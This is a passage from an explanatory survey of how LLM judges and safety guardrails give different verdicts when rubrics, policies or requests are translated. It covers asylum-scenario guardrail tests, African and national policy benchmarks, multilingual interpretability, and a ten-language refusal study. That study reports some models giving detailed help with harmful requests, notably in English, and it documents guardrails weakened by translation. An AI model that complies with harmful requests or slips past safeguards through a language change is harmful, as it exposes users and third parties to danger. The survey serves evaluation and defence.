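| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.2% | 51.7% | 40.3% | 36.7% | 53.2% |

The figures are the average share of requirements that each judge considered met. Switching from English to Arabic made GPT-4o much stricter and Gemini much more lenient about the same work. GPT-4o's verdicts changed especially sharply on requirements about measuring a system's performance. It accepted 59% of them in English and 15% in Arabic, while its verdicts on requirements about loading data changed little.

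Yet the six judges in the study agreed little with each other even within one language, and translation was not the main source of disagreement. Their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.22 in English and between 0.17 and 0.23 in the other languages. A developer who changed the judge could get very different verdicts in the same language.

Mahmood and colleagues also tried leaving GPT-4o's instructions in English while keeping the requirements in Arabic or Hindi. On 20 of the projects, the share of requirements GPT-4o judged to be met barely changed in Arabic, from 23.7% to 24.1%, but fell in Hindi from 42.8% to 23.2%. They had no human verdicts for comparison, so the stricter Hindi verdicts may be more accurate, rather than worse as they assume. Still, mixing languages can change verdicts a great deal, which is a reason to be cautious about the advice to keep rubrics in English.

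Translating a rubric can raise one model's scores and lower another's. Mehrabi and colleagues had four open models score answers from 1 to 5, with the rubric either in English or in the language of the answer. Translating the rubric raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83, lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32, and slightly lowered the scores from two versions of Qwen 2.5. In Yoruba, Aya's score fell by 2.16 points.

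Gemma's increase may have more to do with its low English scores than with translation. With the plain English prompt, it gave reference answers an average of only 2.3 out of 5, far below the other judges, and several other changes to the prompt also raised its scores. Native speakers checked the translated rubrics in only some of the languages, so bad translations may explain part of Aya's decrease.

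On machine translations into African languages, Gemma's correlation with human scores rose from 0.41 to 0.46 when the prompt moved from English to the language of the translation, while Aya's fell from 0.33 to 0.22. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of translating the prompt, because the English version also told the judges not to penalise text for being in another language. Still, whether a team concluded that rubrics need translating would probably depend on which of these judges it tested.

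*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used judge models in several languages or in low-resource languages, and found that many relied on a single judge.

### When the rubric and the answer share a language

A judge may also favour answers in the same language as its rubric. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, noticed signs of this in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with English rubrics. In exploratory checks, English answers to Spanish questions often scored higher than Spanish answers. When they translated the rubrics into Spanish, the average grade of the Spanish answers rose. They gave no figures for these checks, and they dropped the other languages from their main experiments to avoid the problem.

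The first observation alone would prove little, since a model may simply give better medical advice in English. The second is more telling because translating a rubric can't improve an answer. But a Spanish rubric might raise every grade, as the translated rubrics did with Gemma, without favouring Spanish answers in particular. To separate these effects, a study has to combine both rubric languages with both answer languages. Suppose it found these average scores:

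| | English answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|
| **English rubric** | 70 | 62 |
| **Spanish rubric** | 69 | 67 |

English answers score 8 points higher than Spanish answers under the English rubric and 2 points higher under the Spanish one. Averaging the two leads cancels the effect of matching languages and leaves 5 points, which could reflect better answers or a general preference for English. The advantage of sharing a language with the rubric is half the difference between the two leads, or 3 points. If a test used only the English rubric, the full 8 points would look like a difference between the answers.

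The Korean study included all four combinations for its constructed cases, though it measured agreement between models instead of scores:

| | Korean cases | English cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Korean rubric** | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| **English rubric** | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Matching the rubric's language to the case's raised kappa by about 0.03 on average, while using an English rubric raised it by about 0.17. English rubrics produced more agreement even on Korean cases.

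Evidence from other tests is mixed on whether judges favour English. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the preference depended on the question. When the question was in English, judges mostly favoured an English answer over one in another language. Yin asked four judges to compare correct English answers with Chinese translations of the same answers. The judges called a tie in 82% to 98% of the comparisons, and when they did choose, they picked the Chinese version more often.

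Scores for single answers can favour languages with less training text. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) gave judges the same content in many languages and found the highest average scores in Hindi and Hebrew and some of the lowest in Italian, French and Spanish. Models trained specifically to score answers gave English the lowest scores. This may be because judges detect fewer faults in languages they process less well. If so, the higher scores for other languages could partly hide the advantage an English rubric gives to English answers.

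Translating the rubric can also leave the wrong requirement in place. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts the HealthBench rubrics to Japan by changing emergency numbers, drug names and doses, units of measurement and vaccination schedules. If a criterion requires the answer to give the American emergency number, 911, a faithful Japanese translation of it would still fail an answer that correctly tells someone in Japan to call 119, however consistently the judge applied it.

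## What happens when one safety policy is enforced in several languages?

A guardrail is a model or filter that checks a chatbot's inputs or outputs against a safety policy. Many newer guardrails are judge models that use the policy as their rubric, and their verdicts affect users immediately. A guardrail that is stricter under the Farsi version of a policy than under the English one may block a harmless answer, while one that is more lenient may let through advice that the operator meant to stop.

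### How a guardrail applies a written policy

Older guardrails are classifiers trained on thousands of examples that people have labeled according to a policy. To change a rule, the operator has to label new examples and retrain the classifier. Newer guardrails take the written policy as part of their input, so the operator can change a rule by editing a sentence. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes how this lets platforms react quickly to new risks and changing norms.

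OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models of this kind, 20B and the larger 120B. The operator supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model writes its reasoning and then a verdict. A gaming forum could use one to find posts about cheating without first collecting labelled examples. OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

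The written policy doesn't fully determine the decision either. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. Changing the policy could affect only the systems that had it in their prompt. Even in those systems, explicit definitions changed the justifications more than the decisions.

An operator that serves several countries has good reasons to write a single policy: it settles each hard question only once and can promise everyone the same standard. OpenAI publishes ready-made policies on teenagers' safety partly so that developers can apply consistent standards across their systems. Translating the policy lets local staff check it and users read the rules that apply to them. Translation might also help the guardrail, since the policy and the content would be in the same language.

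### Thirty asylum scenarios in English and Farsi

In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Mozilla.ai tested whether guardrails give the same verdicts when their policy is translated. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in English and had a person check the Farsi translations. The scenarios contain questions that asylum seekers might ask a chatbot, or that officials might use to prepare for interviews. In one, a student asks whether parents in Iran can send money in cryptocurrency, and which rules exempt education from sanctions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small each responded to all 30 scenarios in both languages, which gave 180 answers.

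The policy required answers, for example, to recommend a qualified professional on legal or medical matters and not to assume that all refugees have similar backgrounds. A general safety policy could miss some dangers to refugees. Advice to contact one's embassy is harmless for most travellers but may expose a political refugee to persecution.

Three guardrails judged every answer twice, once under the English policy and once under the Farsi one. FlowJudge scored answers from 1 to 5, Glider scored them from 0 to 4, and GPT-5-nano marked them pass or fail. For FlowJudge and Glider, the researchers counted a discrepancy when the two scores differed by at least two points, to exclude trivial differences such as 4 versus 5. For GPT-5-nano, they counted every change between pass and fail.

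| Guardrail | Gemini's answers | GPT-4o's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10% | 13% | 21% |
| Glider | 36% | 40% | 53% |

These are the shares of answers with a discrepancy when only the policy's language changed. GPT-5-nano's rates aren't directly comparable with the others, because a slight change in its judgment near the pass mark counts as a discrepancy, while a drop from 3 to 2 on Glider's scale does not.

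Glider usually gave lower scores under the Farsi policy. Its average for Mistral's English answers, for example, fell from 2.46 to 1.26. Its explanations under that policy suggest that it had trouble understanding the text. It often criticised answers for names and terms they didn't contain, and it once assumed that a user was Syrian although the user hadn't mentioned a nationality. These errors look like the result of weak training in Farsi, because a slight difference in what the Farsi and English words for "accurate" cover wouldn't make a model invent names.

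### Why FlowJudge's scores seemed so stable

The Mozilla.ai researchers point out that FlowJudge's low discrepancy rates may just reflect leniency. Its average scores ranged from 4.16 to 4.96 out of 5, compared with 3.55 to 4.53 for a human annotator. A guardrail that gives nearly every answer a 4 or a 5 can't produce many two-point differences.

The two-point threshold also missed a large shift in scores. FlowJudge gave Mistral's 30 English answers an average of 4.20 under the English policy and 4.86 under the Farsi one, a total rise of about 20 points. Only one of Mistral's 60 answers changed by two points or more, which gives the published discrepancy rate of 1.7%, and that answer could account for at most 4 of the 20 points. If FlowJudge gave whole-number scores, at least 16 other answers must have risen by exactly one point, so the language of the policy changed the scores of more than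 half of the English answers.

The effect of such a shift depends on the operator's pass mark. An operator that blocks only scores of 1 and 2 might never notice it, but one that requires a 5 would let through many more answers under the Farsi policy.

FlowJudge also missed that the Farsi answers were worse than the English ones. The annotator gave Mistral's answers an average of 4.10 in English and 3.55 in Farsi. FlowJudge's averages across both policies were 4.53 and 4.74, so it rated the Farsi answers higher. A guardrail that is consistently this lenient would give a Farsi-speaking asylum seeker little protection.

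### Was the English policy more accurate?

GPT-5-nano marked 29 of the 180 answers as failing under the English policy and 20 under its Farsi translation, while the human annotator marked only 7 as failing. The widest gap was again on Mistral's English answers, where GPT-5-nano failed 11 under the English policy and 3 under the Farsi one, and the annotator failed none. On those answers, the verdicts under the Farsi policy were therefore closer to the annotator's. The comparison is rough because the researchers converted the annotator's ratings into passes and fails.

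GPT-5-nano's verdict changed with the policy's language on 15% of answers, averaged over the three answering models. Because GPT-5-nano failed so few answers, that corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.37, if the failure rates above are typical of all its runs.

Some of these changes may be noise. The researchers averaged GPT-5-nano's discrepancy rates over three runs, but the published results don't include a repeat baseline. FlowJudge and Glider ran only once because of limits on time and memory.

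A single annotator, one of the study's authors, provided the human scores. The annotator is fluent in Farsi, has worked on refugee issues, and scored each answer once, assuming that the two versions of the policy mean the same thing. If a Farsi term in the policy covered more cases than its English counterpart, some of the guardrails' changes would be correct, but this design couldn't show that.

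The guardrails were also small. FlowJudge has 3.8 billion parameters (Vaahtio, 2025, *Phi-4 as an LLM Evaluator*), and Flow AI's *Flow-Judge-v0.1* page lists English as the model's only language. Larger models may do better. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, found that translating a user's request changed small guardrails' verdicts more in rarer languages, while frontier models' error rates moved by about a point at most. But they kept the guardrails' instructions in English, so their result doesn't show how frontier models handle a translated policy.

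The policy itself may be part of the problem, because it requires accurate answers. A guardrail without a search tool can't check a deadline for an asylum appeal, so its verdict is a guess. In a follow-up, *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026), Mozilla.ai had 35 conference participants compare judges with and without such tools. The verdicts agreed 90% of the time. Mozilla.ai has yet to publish its planned comparisons of English with Farsi and Spanish.

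### Policies written for African countries

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) is a test set for guardrails that starts from local concerns instead of a general policy. Its questions were written by 155 experts from six African countries, including health workers, lawyers, teachers and religious leaders. One question concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm. From each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond in the expert's country. Other models then wrote one conversation that follows the rules and one that breaks them.

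The policies address local concerns, but GPT-5 wrote them in English, and Google Translate translated the policies and conversations into ten African languages. UbuntuGuard therefore also tests what happens when an operator translates a policy. Abdullahi and colleagues had guardrails judge the African-language conversations under both the English and the translated policies. They report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a guardrail misses violations or raises false alarms.

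| Model | English conversations, English policies | African-language conversations, English policies | African-language conversations, translated policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Ten of the models either accept a custom policy or are general-purpose. When the policy was translated, eight of them did worse, while DynaGuard and a small Qwen model did better. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's score fell the most, to 52.0. A guardrail that flagged every conversation would score about 67 if half the conversations broke the rules.

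Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that safety training made the larger model too dependent on English patterns. The model it was built from fell less, to 64.6, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. General knowledge of the languages doesn't explain the result, since the larger model answered more knowledge questions correctly than the smaller one in both Swahili and Yoruba (OpenAI, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, 2025).

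Bad translation may explain some of the losses. An automatic check rated the translated policies lower than the translated conversations in every language. In Igbo, the policies averaged 43 out of 100 and the conversations 92. Abdullahi and colleagues kept only pairs in which both scored above 70, which cut the Igbo test set from 388 pairs to 98. They set that threshold after one native speaker of each of four languages had reviewed 20 pairs. An operator that paid for professional translations might see smaller losses.

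UbuntuGuard gives good evidence that a machine-translated policy can make a guardrail less accurate, and that keeping the policy in English doesn't solve the whole problem. However, it measures accuracy, not how often verdicts change between languages.

The experts' local knowledge also doesn't guarantee that the policies match local judgment. GPT-5 chose the rules, and the models that wrote the conversations were told which conversations to make compliant. A high score shows that a guardrail can recognise the intended violations, but not that people in Ghana or Kenya would consider the same conversations violations.

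### Separate rules from each country's regulations

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI from 13 countries and used them without translation. GPT-5 extracted rules from each document in its original language, and language models wrote test cases in that language. The rules cover harmful content as well as duties such as labelling AI-generated material or keeping a human in charge.

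When given the relevant rule, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model reached an F1 of 85 on direct requests, 84 on requests set in a professional context and 61 on chatbot answers. On the answers, it raised almost no false alarms but caught only 44% of violations. BabelGuard-7B, which Zhao and colleagues trained partly on their own cases, scored 97, 90 and 66 in the same three categories.

Giving BabelGuard the relevant rule seems to help. Zhao and colleagues trained a version of the model without a tenth of the rules, then tested it on cases involving those rules. Supplying the missing rule raised its average F1 from 61 to 75.

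BabelGuard's scores were also similar across languages, ranging from 88 to 93 on the professional requests. BabelSafe can show whether a guardrail follows each country's rules about equally well, but not whether it gives the same case the same verdict in different languages, because each language has its own rules and cases. The Chinese list contains 157 rules and the Turkish one only 10. A guardrail could score 90 in both languages and still treat any case they had in common differently.

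The labels are uncertain too. Five language models labelled each case, and Zhao and colleagues kept only the cases on which at least four agreed. When people who spoke the language judged a sample, their individual verdicts matched the labels 88% of the time for direct requests but only 73% for chatbot answers. Many of the answers are deliberately close to the boundary of a rule, so some of the guardrails' apparent errors may be defensible readings of the rule.

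Separate rules for each language can differ even when they are based on the same law. The Dutch, German, Italian and Spanish rules come from the EU AI Act alone, which has an official version in each language. Yet GPT-5 produced 41 rules for Dutch, 45 for Italian and 40 for Spanish, and grouped them under different headings.

Random variation is probably not the main reason the lists differ. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the Dutch extraction five times, the runs averaged 41 rules and preserved the meaning of 98.5% of the original rules. The lists may still cover the same conduct, since one list can split a duty into two rules where another combines them. Having a guardrail judge the same translated cases under all four lists would show whether the differences affect its verdicts.

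### Other guardrails that take a custom policy

Developers of other guardrails usually test languages and custom policies separately. OpenAI's multilingual test of gpt-oss-safeguard used knowledge questions in 14 languages, and OpenAI notes that this test doesn't assess how well the models apply a policy. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small NVIDIA model that covers 12 languages and accepts custom policies. The model averaged about 85 on multilingual tests and about the same on custom-policy tests, but a model could do well on both and still apply a translated policy badly.

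*SingGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail from the Chinese company Ant Group, reports that translating an example can weaken its harmful intent or change whether it breaks a rule. The developers therefore checked each translated training example against the policy again. They also trained the model on the same content under different rules, so that it would learn to follow the current policy. Combining these methods could produce a direct test of consistency, with the same cases and rules in every language and the correct verdicts checked in each.

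Sometimes a policy needs additions that a translator wouldn't think to make. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a guardrail that stops employees from sending confidential material to AI coding assistants. About a third of its 2,000 artificial test prompts were in Korean. The most effective change to the policy was a rule about the markings that Korean documents use to show restricted information. A faithful translation of an English list of markings could leave out the Korean ones.

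## How much comes from word meanings, and how much from uneven training?

The guardrail that criticised answers for names they didn't contain was almost certainly weak in Farsi. GPT-4, in contrast, followed a real division in Russian when it used *siniy* for some blues and *goluboy* for others. When a verdict changes with the language, the cause is usually harder to identify, because several causes can produce the same change. But each cause should change a different set of other verdicts, which researchers can test.

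### Five causes and their predictions

Suppose a policy bans help with gambling, and a guardrail flags a question about running a school raffle in English but passes it in Portuguese. The Portuguese word for gambling might not cover raffles, or the translator might have picked a word that means casino games. The guardrail might have been trained on too little Portuguese to recognise the word for a raffle, or on Portuguese texts that describe raffles as harmless fun. Or its developer might have used almost entirely English examples when training it to flag gambling.

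| Cause | Verdicts that should change | What should remove the change |
|---|---|---|
| Different word meanings | Those on which speakers of the two languages also differ, in the same direction | Replacing the word with a description of what it covers |
| Bad translation | Those that depend on the mistranslated passage, in most models | A better translation |
| Thin training data | Many unrelated ones, with less stable answers in rarer languages | More training text in the language |
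| Opinions common in a language's texts | Those on contested subjects | Stating which standard to apply |
| Safety or preference training mostly in English | Refusals and sensitive topics, by amounts that differ between developers | Similar training in the other language |

More training text should also help to show whether a gap between a model's languages comes from word meanings or from a lack of data. As a model learns more Japanese, its judgments should move towards those of Japanese speakers. The gap between its Japanese and English judgments should then grow if Japanese and English speakers use a word differently, and shrink if they use it in the same way.

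A model trained on little Japanese text may also apply the English concept in Japanese. Its answers would then not flip between the two languages, but it would still be wrong by the standard of Japanese speakers. Limited training data can therefore hide a difference in meaning as well as create the appearance of one.

### Which way do the answers move?

The stories about Tom, who has only read about skiing, and Ken, who owes his singing to an operation, are good cases for applying these predictions. A model that matches both English and Japanese speakers should answer yes more often about Tom in Japanese than in English, and less often about Ken.

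Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, put these stories to four chatbots in 2024. They asked each question five times, or ten if the answers varied. They added a swimming story built like the skiing one and a cycling story built like the karaoke one. They also gave all four stories to GPT-4o, the model behind both ChatGPT-4o and Copilot, 20 or 100 times each. The table gives the change in yes answers from English to Japanese, in percentage points:

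| | Skiing | Karaoke | Swimming | Cycling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +49 | −62 | no data | no data |
| Copilot | +100 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Gemini | +50 | +100 | no English answer | −100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | +40 |
| Claude 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| GPT-4o (temperature 1.0) | 0 | −26 | 0 | −88 |

On the first two stories, Copilot's answers shifted in the same directions as people's, as expected if it had learned what each language's phrase covers. Gemini's answers went up on both, which looks like a tendency to say yes in Japanese. But its answers about cycling fell by 100 points, even though the cycling and karaoke stories have the same structure. Gemini's answers therefore probably depended on details of each story.

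ChatGPT-4o's zeros on these two stories look like one concept used in both languages. That concept differs from the English one, because ChatGPT-4o, unlike most English speakers, said even in English that Ken didn't know how to sing well. The model's concept may require both a learned method and an ability. On the karaoke story, its rate of yes answers also couldn't drop from English to Japanese as people's did, because it was already zero in English.

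Five trials are too few to measure such shifts precisely. A chatbot that says yes 30% of the time will give five noes in a row about one time in six, so a zero in the table could hide a moderate shift. Copilot's largest shifts are too large to be sampling noise. If its rate of yes answers were the same in both languages, five yeses in one and five noes in the other would occur in at most about one test in 500.

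The small number of stories is a bigger problem than the number of trials. Copilot and Gemini were the only chatbots that moved on both of the original stories. If the direction of each movement were random, there would be a 44% chance that at least one of the two matched the human pattern. With ten new stories, five of each kind, a chatbot would match all ten directions by luck only about once in 1,000 tests.

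Misunderstanding can also produce a shift as large as any in the table. In a control story about knowing how to solve a puzzle, the expected answer was yes in both languages. Copilot answered yes five times in English and no five times in Japanese, and its explanation showed it had misunderstood the question. Each chatbot also made its own translations, so the four may not have judged the same Japanese text.

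The longer runs on GPT-4o are more informative. In 80 Japanese attempts across two temperatures, it never said that someone who had learned only from books and videos knew how to ski or swim. Switching to Japanese changed its answers only on the stories about people with an ability but no training, where it said less often that they knew how. This matches half of the human pattern, but a general tendency to say no in Japanese would also produce it.

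### Inside a multilingual model

Testing a model's answers can't show whether it has one concept of knowing how or two. Interpretability researchers look inside the model, at the layers that turn a prompt into a prediction of the next word. Most of their evidence fits a three-stage account: the early layers process the words of the input language, the middle layers represent much of the meaning in a form shared across languages, and the last layers choose words in the output language.

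Early studies suggested that English had a special role. According to *LinguaMap* (2026), Wendler and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama 2 passed through English-like representations even when the input and output were both in other languages. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied whole sentences with the logit lens, which converts a layer's representation into the nearest word in the model's vocabulary. As Llama 3.1 70B completed a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in English before the French words appeared. Grammatical words such as *du* mostly did not appear in English first.

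The share of words that passed through English depended on the model. For Mandarin output, it was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, which Google trained mainly on English, and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which covers 23 languages. The lens probably exaggerates the role of English, because even a concept that belongs to no language has a nearest word, and in a vocabulary dominated by English that word will often be English.

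Schut and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. They pushed models to write about a topic, such as animals, by adding a vector for that topic to the models' internal activity. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked better than ones made from sentences in the output language.

In a 2025 study in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They broke the model's activity into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Of 27 features in the parts they identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. Replacing the features that track the language changed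 the language of the answer but not its meaning.

English still had an advantage in Claude, because the shared features for "large" often had stronger direct links to English words than to words in the other languages. The researchers concluded that the representation is multilingual, with English as its default output. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts.

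Models can develop shared representations without any English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They trained another model on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. To measure sharing, they scored how evenly each feature responded across the five languages:

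score = −(sum of p × log p over the languages) / log 5

Here p is the share of a feature's activity that falls in one language. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, one that responds equally in two languages scores about 0.43, and one that responds equally in all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the average score rose towards the middle layers and fell again near the output, whatever the mixture of languages, even in the model trained without English. But more English in the training text increased the overlap between the other languages' features and English ones from 77% to 84%.

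Performance was still better in English, and Harrasse and colleagues traced much of the gap to the first and last layers. The tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces for the model, split many Arabic words into small fragments that the first layers had to reassemble. When the researchers trained a model further in Arabic, Chinese or German, the last layers changed most. A model can therefore have a sound shared concept but still misinterpret a word or fail to produce the answer.

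In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) found that sharing between languages begins early in training. They examined 26 saved stages of EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. In their main example, they overwrote the model's representation of the Estonian word for "skirt" as it translated the word into French. The replacement was a representation of "mill" averaged from Spanish-to-English and Polish-to-Russian translations, and the model wrote *moulin*, French for "mill". Compared with ordinary translation, such swaps worked best when the output was English, less well for Chinese and least well for Russian, the same order as the languages' shares of the training text.

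### A shared concept can still have different boundaries

These experiments mostly use words whose translations apply to nearly the same things. A feature that responds to both "small" and *petit* doesn't show that the two words stop applying at the same size, and none of the studies tested borderline cases.

Some of the EuroLLM results suggest how sharing representations could erase a difference between languages. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model sometimes translated it as "avocado" where the word list expected "attorney", but switched to "attorney" when Körner and colleagues inserted a representation averaged over other languages. Its translation of Spanish *mañana* likewise changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". Averaging kept the sense that most of the languages shared and lost the sense specific to a particular word.

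The researchers did that averaging themselves, so the result doesn't show that models lose such senses in normal use. But if a model built its representation of "knowing how" mainly from English text, it could lose the Japanese usage in a similar way. This isn't inevitable, since GPT-4 distinguishes the two Russian blues.

Concepts that matter for moderation may be shared less evenly. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, studied seven of them, including fairness, toxicity and harmfulness, in 16 languages. For harmfulness, they paired harmless requests with harmful ones, such as a request for a breakfast tutorial with one for a bomb-making tutorial. In each language, they averaged the differences between the model's representations of the paired requests to get a direction that represents harmfulness. In a version of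 Llama 2, which Meta trained overwhelmingly on English, the English directions were noticeably different from those of the other languages. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance in training text, but they used Google Translate for every language except English, so translation errors may account for some of the difference.

Mizumoto and colleagues doubt that such internal evidence can settle what a model means because, they argue, meaning depends on norms. If a model had the same internal representation of "knowing how" in both languages but answered as each language's speakers do, they would say it was following each language's norms. That seems correct for an operator who only needs the right verdict, but the internal evidence is still useful for predicting verdicts on untested cases.

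### Toasters in 17 languages

Facts about ordinary objects are a cleaner test of the effect of limited training in a language, because the right answer rarely depends on the language. *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) contains pairs of sentences about 521 concepts in 17 languages. One sentence in each pair is true, such as "A toaster is used for heating food." The other replaces the concept with a related one, such as a coffee maker, a refrigerator or a kettle, or with a random one, such as a wren.

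They tested Llama 3.1 8B by asking it directly, comparing the probabilities it gave to the two sentences, and training a simple classifier to distinguish the sentences using the model's internal activity. The model did fairly well in English and much worse in some languages with less training text, such as Hungarian and Catalan. The high scores all came from the random pairs. Scores also tended to be lower in languages with more complex word forms.

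Limited training in some languages can explain most of these gaps, but differences in word meaning can't, because speakers of all 17 languages presumably agree about what toasters do. Meaning could play a small part in the near misses, since whether a kettle heats food depends on whether the word for food also covers drinks.

Translation errors are less likely than usual to explain the gaps between languages, because people reviewed the translated concepts and properties in every language. But GPT-4o then assembled these into sentences, which aren't always grammatical. In the paper's Hungarian example, the word for "toaster" lacks the ending that marks it as the object of the verb. Languages with many endings have more room for such errors, which may explain some of their low scores. He and colleagues also tested only one small model, and larger ones may have smaller gaps.

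### Refusals in ten languages

Whether a model helps with a harmful request depends on its safety training as well as its grasp of the language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They gave 315 requests, most of them clearly harmful, to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, in ten languages including English and Javanese. They ran most of the models at several randomness settings, for 61 configurations in total, and collected ten answers to each request from each configuration in each language. GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million responses, which the researchers then sorted into safe and unsafe.

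Their method, item response theory, comes from exam scoring. It estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of who gets what right. Here the models are the students, and a safe response counts as a right answer:

chance of a safe response = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language than in English |
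| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much harder requests in general are in this language |
| τ | The extra difficulty of this particular request in this language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

The function σ turns the result into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. If α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0, the model responds safely in English 88% of the time. If δ is −0.5, γ is 0.5 and τ is 1 for the Swahili version, the result inside the brackets is 0 and the rate falls to 50%. An ordinary failure rate would show the fall but not its source, while the equation attributes half of the two-point change inside the brackets to something about this request in Swahili.

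The terms correspond roughly to different causes. If Swahili is hard for every model because training text is scarce, that should appear mainly in γ. The effect of one developer's approach to safety training should appear in δ, and the effect of a mistranslated request or a word whose meaning differs between languages should appear in τ.

### Translation quality explained little of the typical gap

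The rank correlation between automatic measures of translation quality and τ was about −0.10, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation. But severe mistranslations caused some of the largest gaps. The Bengali version of a request about hot-wiring a car asks how to warm one up, and only 43% of the responses to it counted as safe. Translations of this request account for seven of the 15 largest gaps in the study.

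A rank correlation gives little weight to a few extreme cases, so the 1% figure means that translation quality hardly matters for a typical request. A single mistranslated word can still change the result completely. The automatic measures agreed only weakly with native speakers about which translations were good, which would tend to lower the correlation. But when Zhang and colleagues used the native speakers' ratings instead, the correlation was even weaker, at −0.01.

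Native speakers then examined 30 requests that had very large gaps despite perfect translations. In 12 of them they found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a mention of the American Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. An unfamiliar concept is different from a word that covers different cases, but five of the 12 requests also came across differently, for example as less threatening or less specific, which is closer to a difference in meaning. The other 18 gaps remain unexplained.

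Large gaps were more common for physical crimes such as theft than for abstract harms such as discrimination. If word meanings were the main cause, we might expect the opposite, because Liu and colleagues found in Bible translations that concrete concepts match one to one across languages more often than abstract ones. But the hot-wiring request inflates the figure for theft, so this difference is weak evidence either way.

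### Some models failed most often in English

English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of Anthropic's five. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so counting each model once is more informative, and gives 6 of 16. On a second set of requests, English was the least safe language in 22 of 53 configurations, which included some GPT configurations and fewer Grok ones than in the first set.

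The gap was largest for Grok without reasoning, which gave unsafe responses to 35.4% of English requests and 18.8% of Bengali ones. A model that can't understand Bengali might seem safe only because it doesn't answer the question. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in Grok and found that it failed to understand the request in 2.2% of responses overall. Removing those responses changed the unsafe rates by less than a percentage point. The researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and responses from the affected models, and found detailed help in English alongside short refusals in rarer languages.

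Scarce training data and mostly English safety training should both make models less safe in rare languages. Many GPT models fit this prediction, failing most often in Swahili or Javanese. Grok and DeepSeek don't, and differences between the languages can't explain why developers' models differ in this way. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have aimed for different balances of helpfulness and safety, but they don't explain the mechanism. Grok and DeepSeek may have learned to be helpful mainly from English examples, and this helpfulness may have carried over to Bengali less well than refusal did.

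Thin training may instead make answers less stable. When the researchers repeated the same request several times, the responses were more likely to vary between safe and unsafe if the request was in a rarer language. A study that asked each question only once would count some of this instability as flips between languages.

A model may classify a request as harmful and still help, so whether it refuses also doesn't show what it treats a word as covering. Models that refused requests involving one kind of harm generally refused the others too, which suggests a general tendency to refuse or comply more than a separate boundary for each concept.

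### Which cause fits which concept?

Nobody can yet say what share of flips each cause produces, because no study has measured all five on the same cases. Which cause has the strongest evidence depends on the kind of concept.

The evidence that differences between languages come from word meanings is strongest for colours, where maps from human speakers confirm several of the divisions that GPT-4 made. GPT-4 also used too many rare colour names, which is a fault of training, but it did so in English too, so uneven training across languages isn't the main reason. There is strong evidence that the English and Japanese phrases for "knowing how" differ in meaning, but little evidence that models have learned the difference. GPT-4o's main error in Japanese was that it disagreed with Japanese speakers about people who learn from books.

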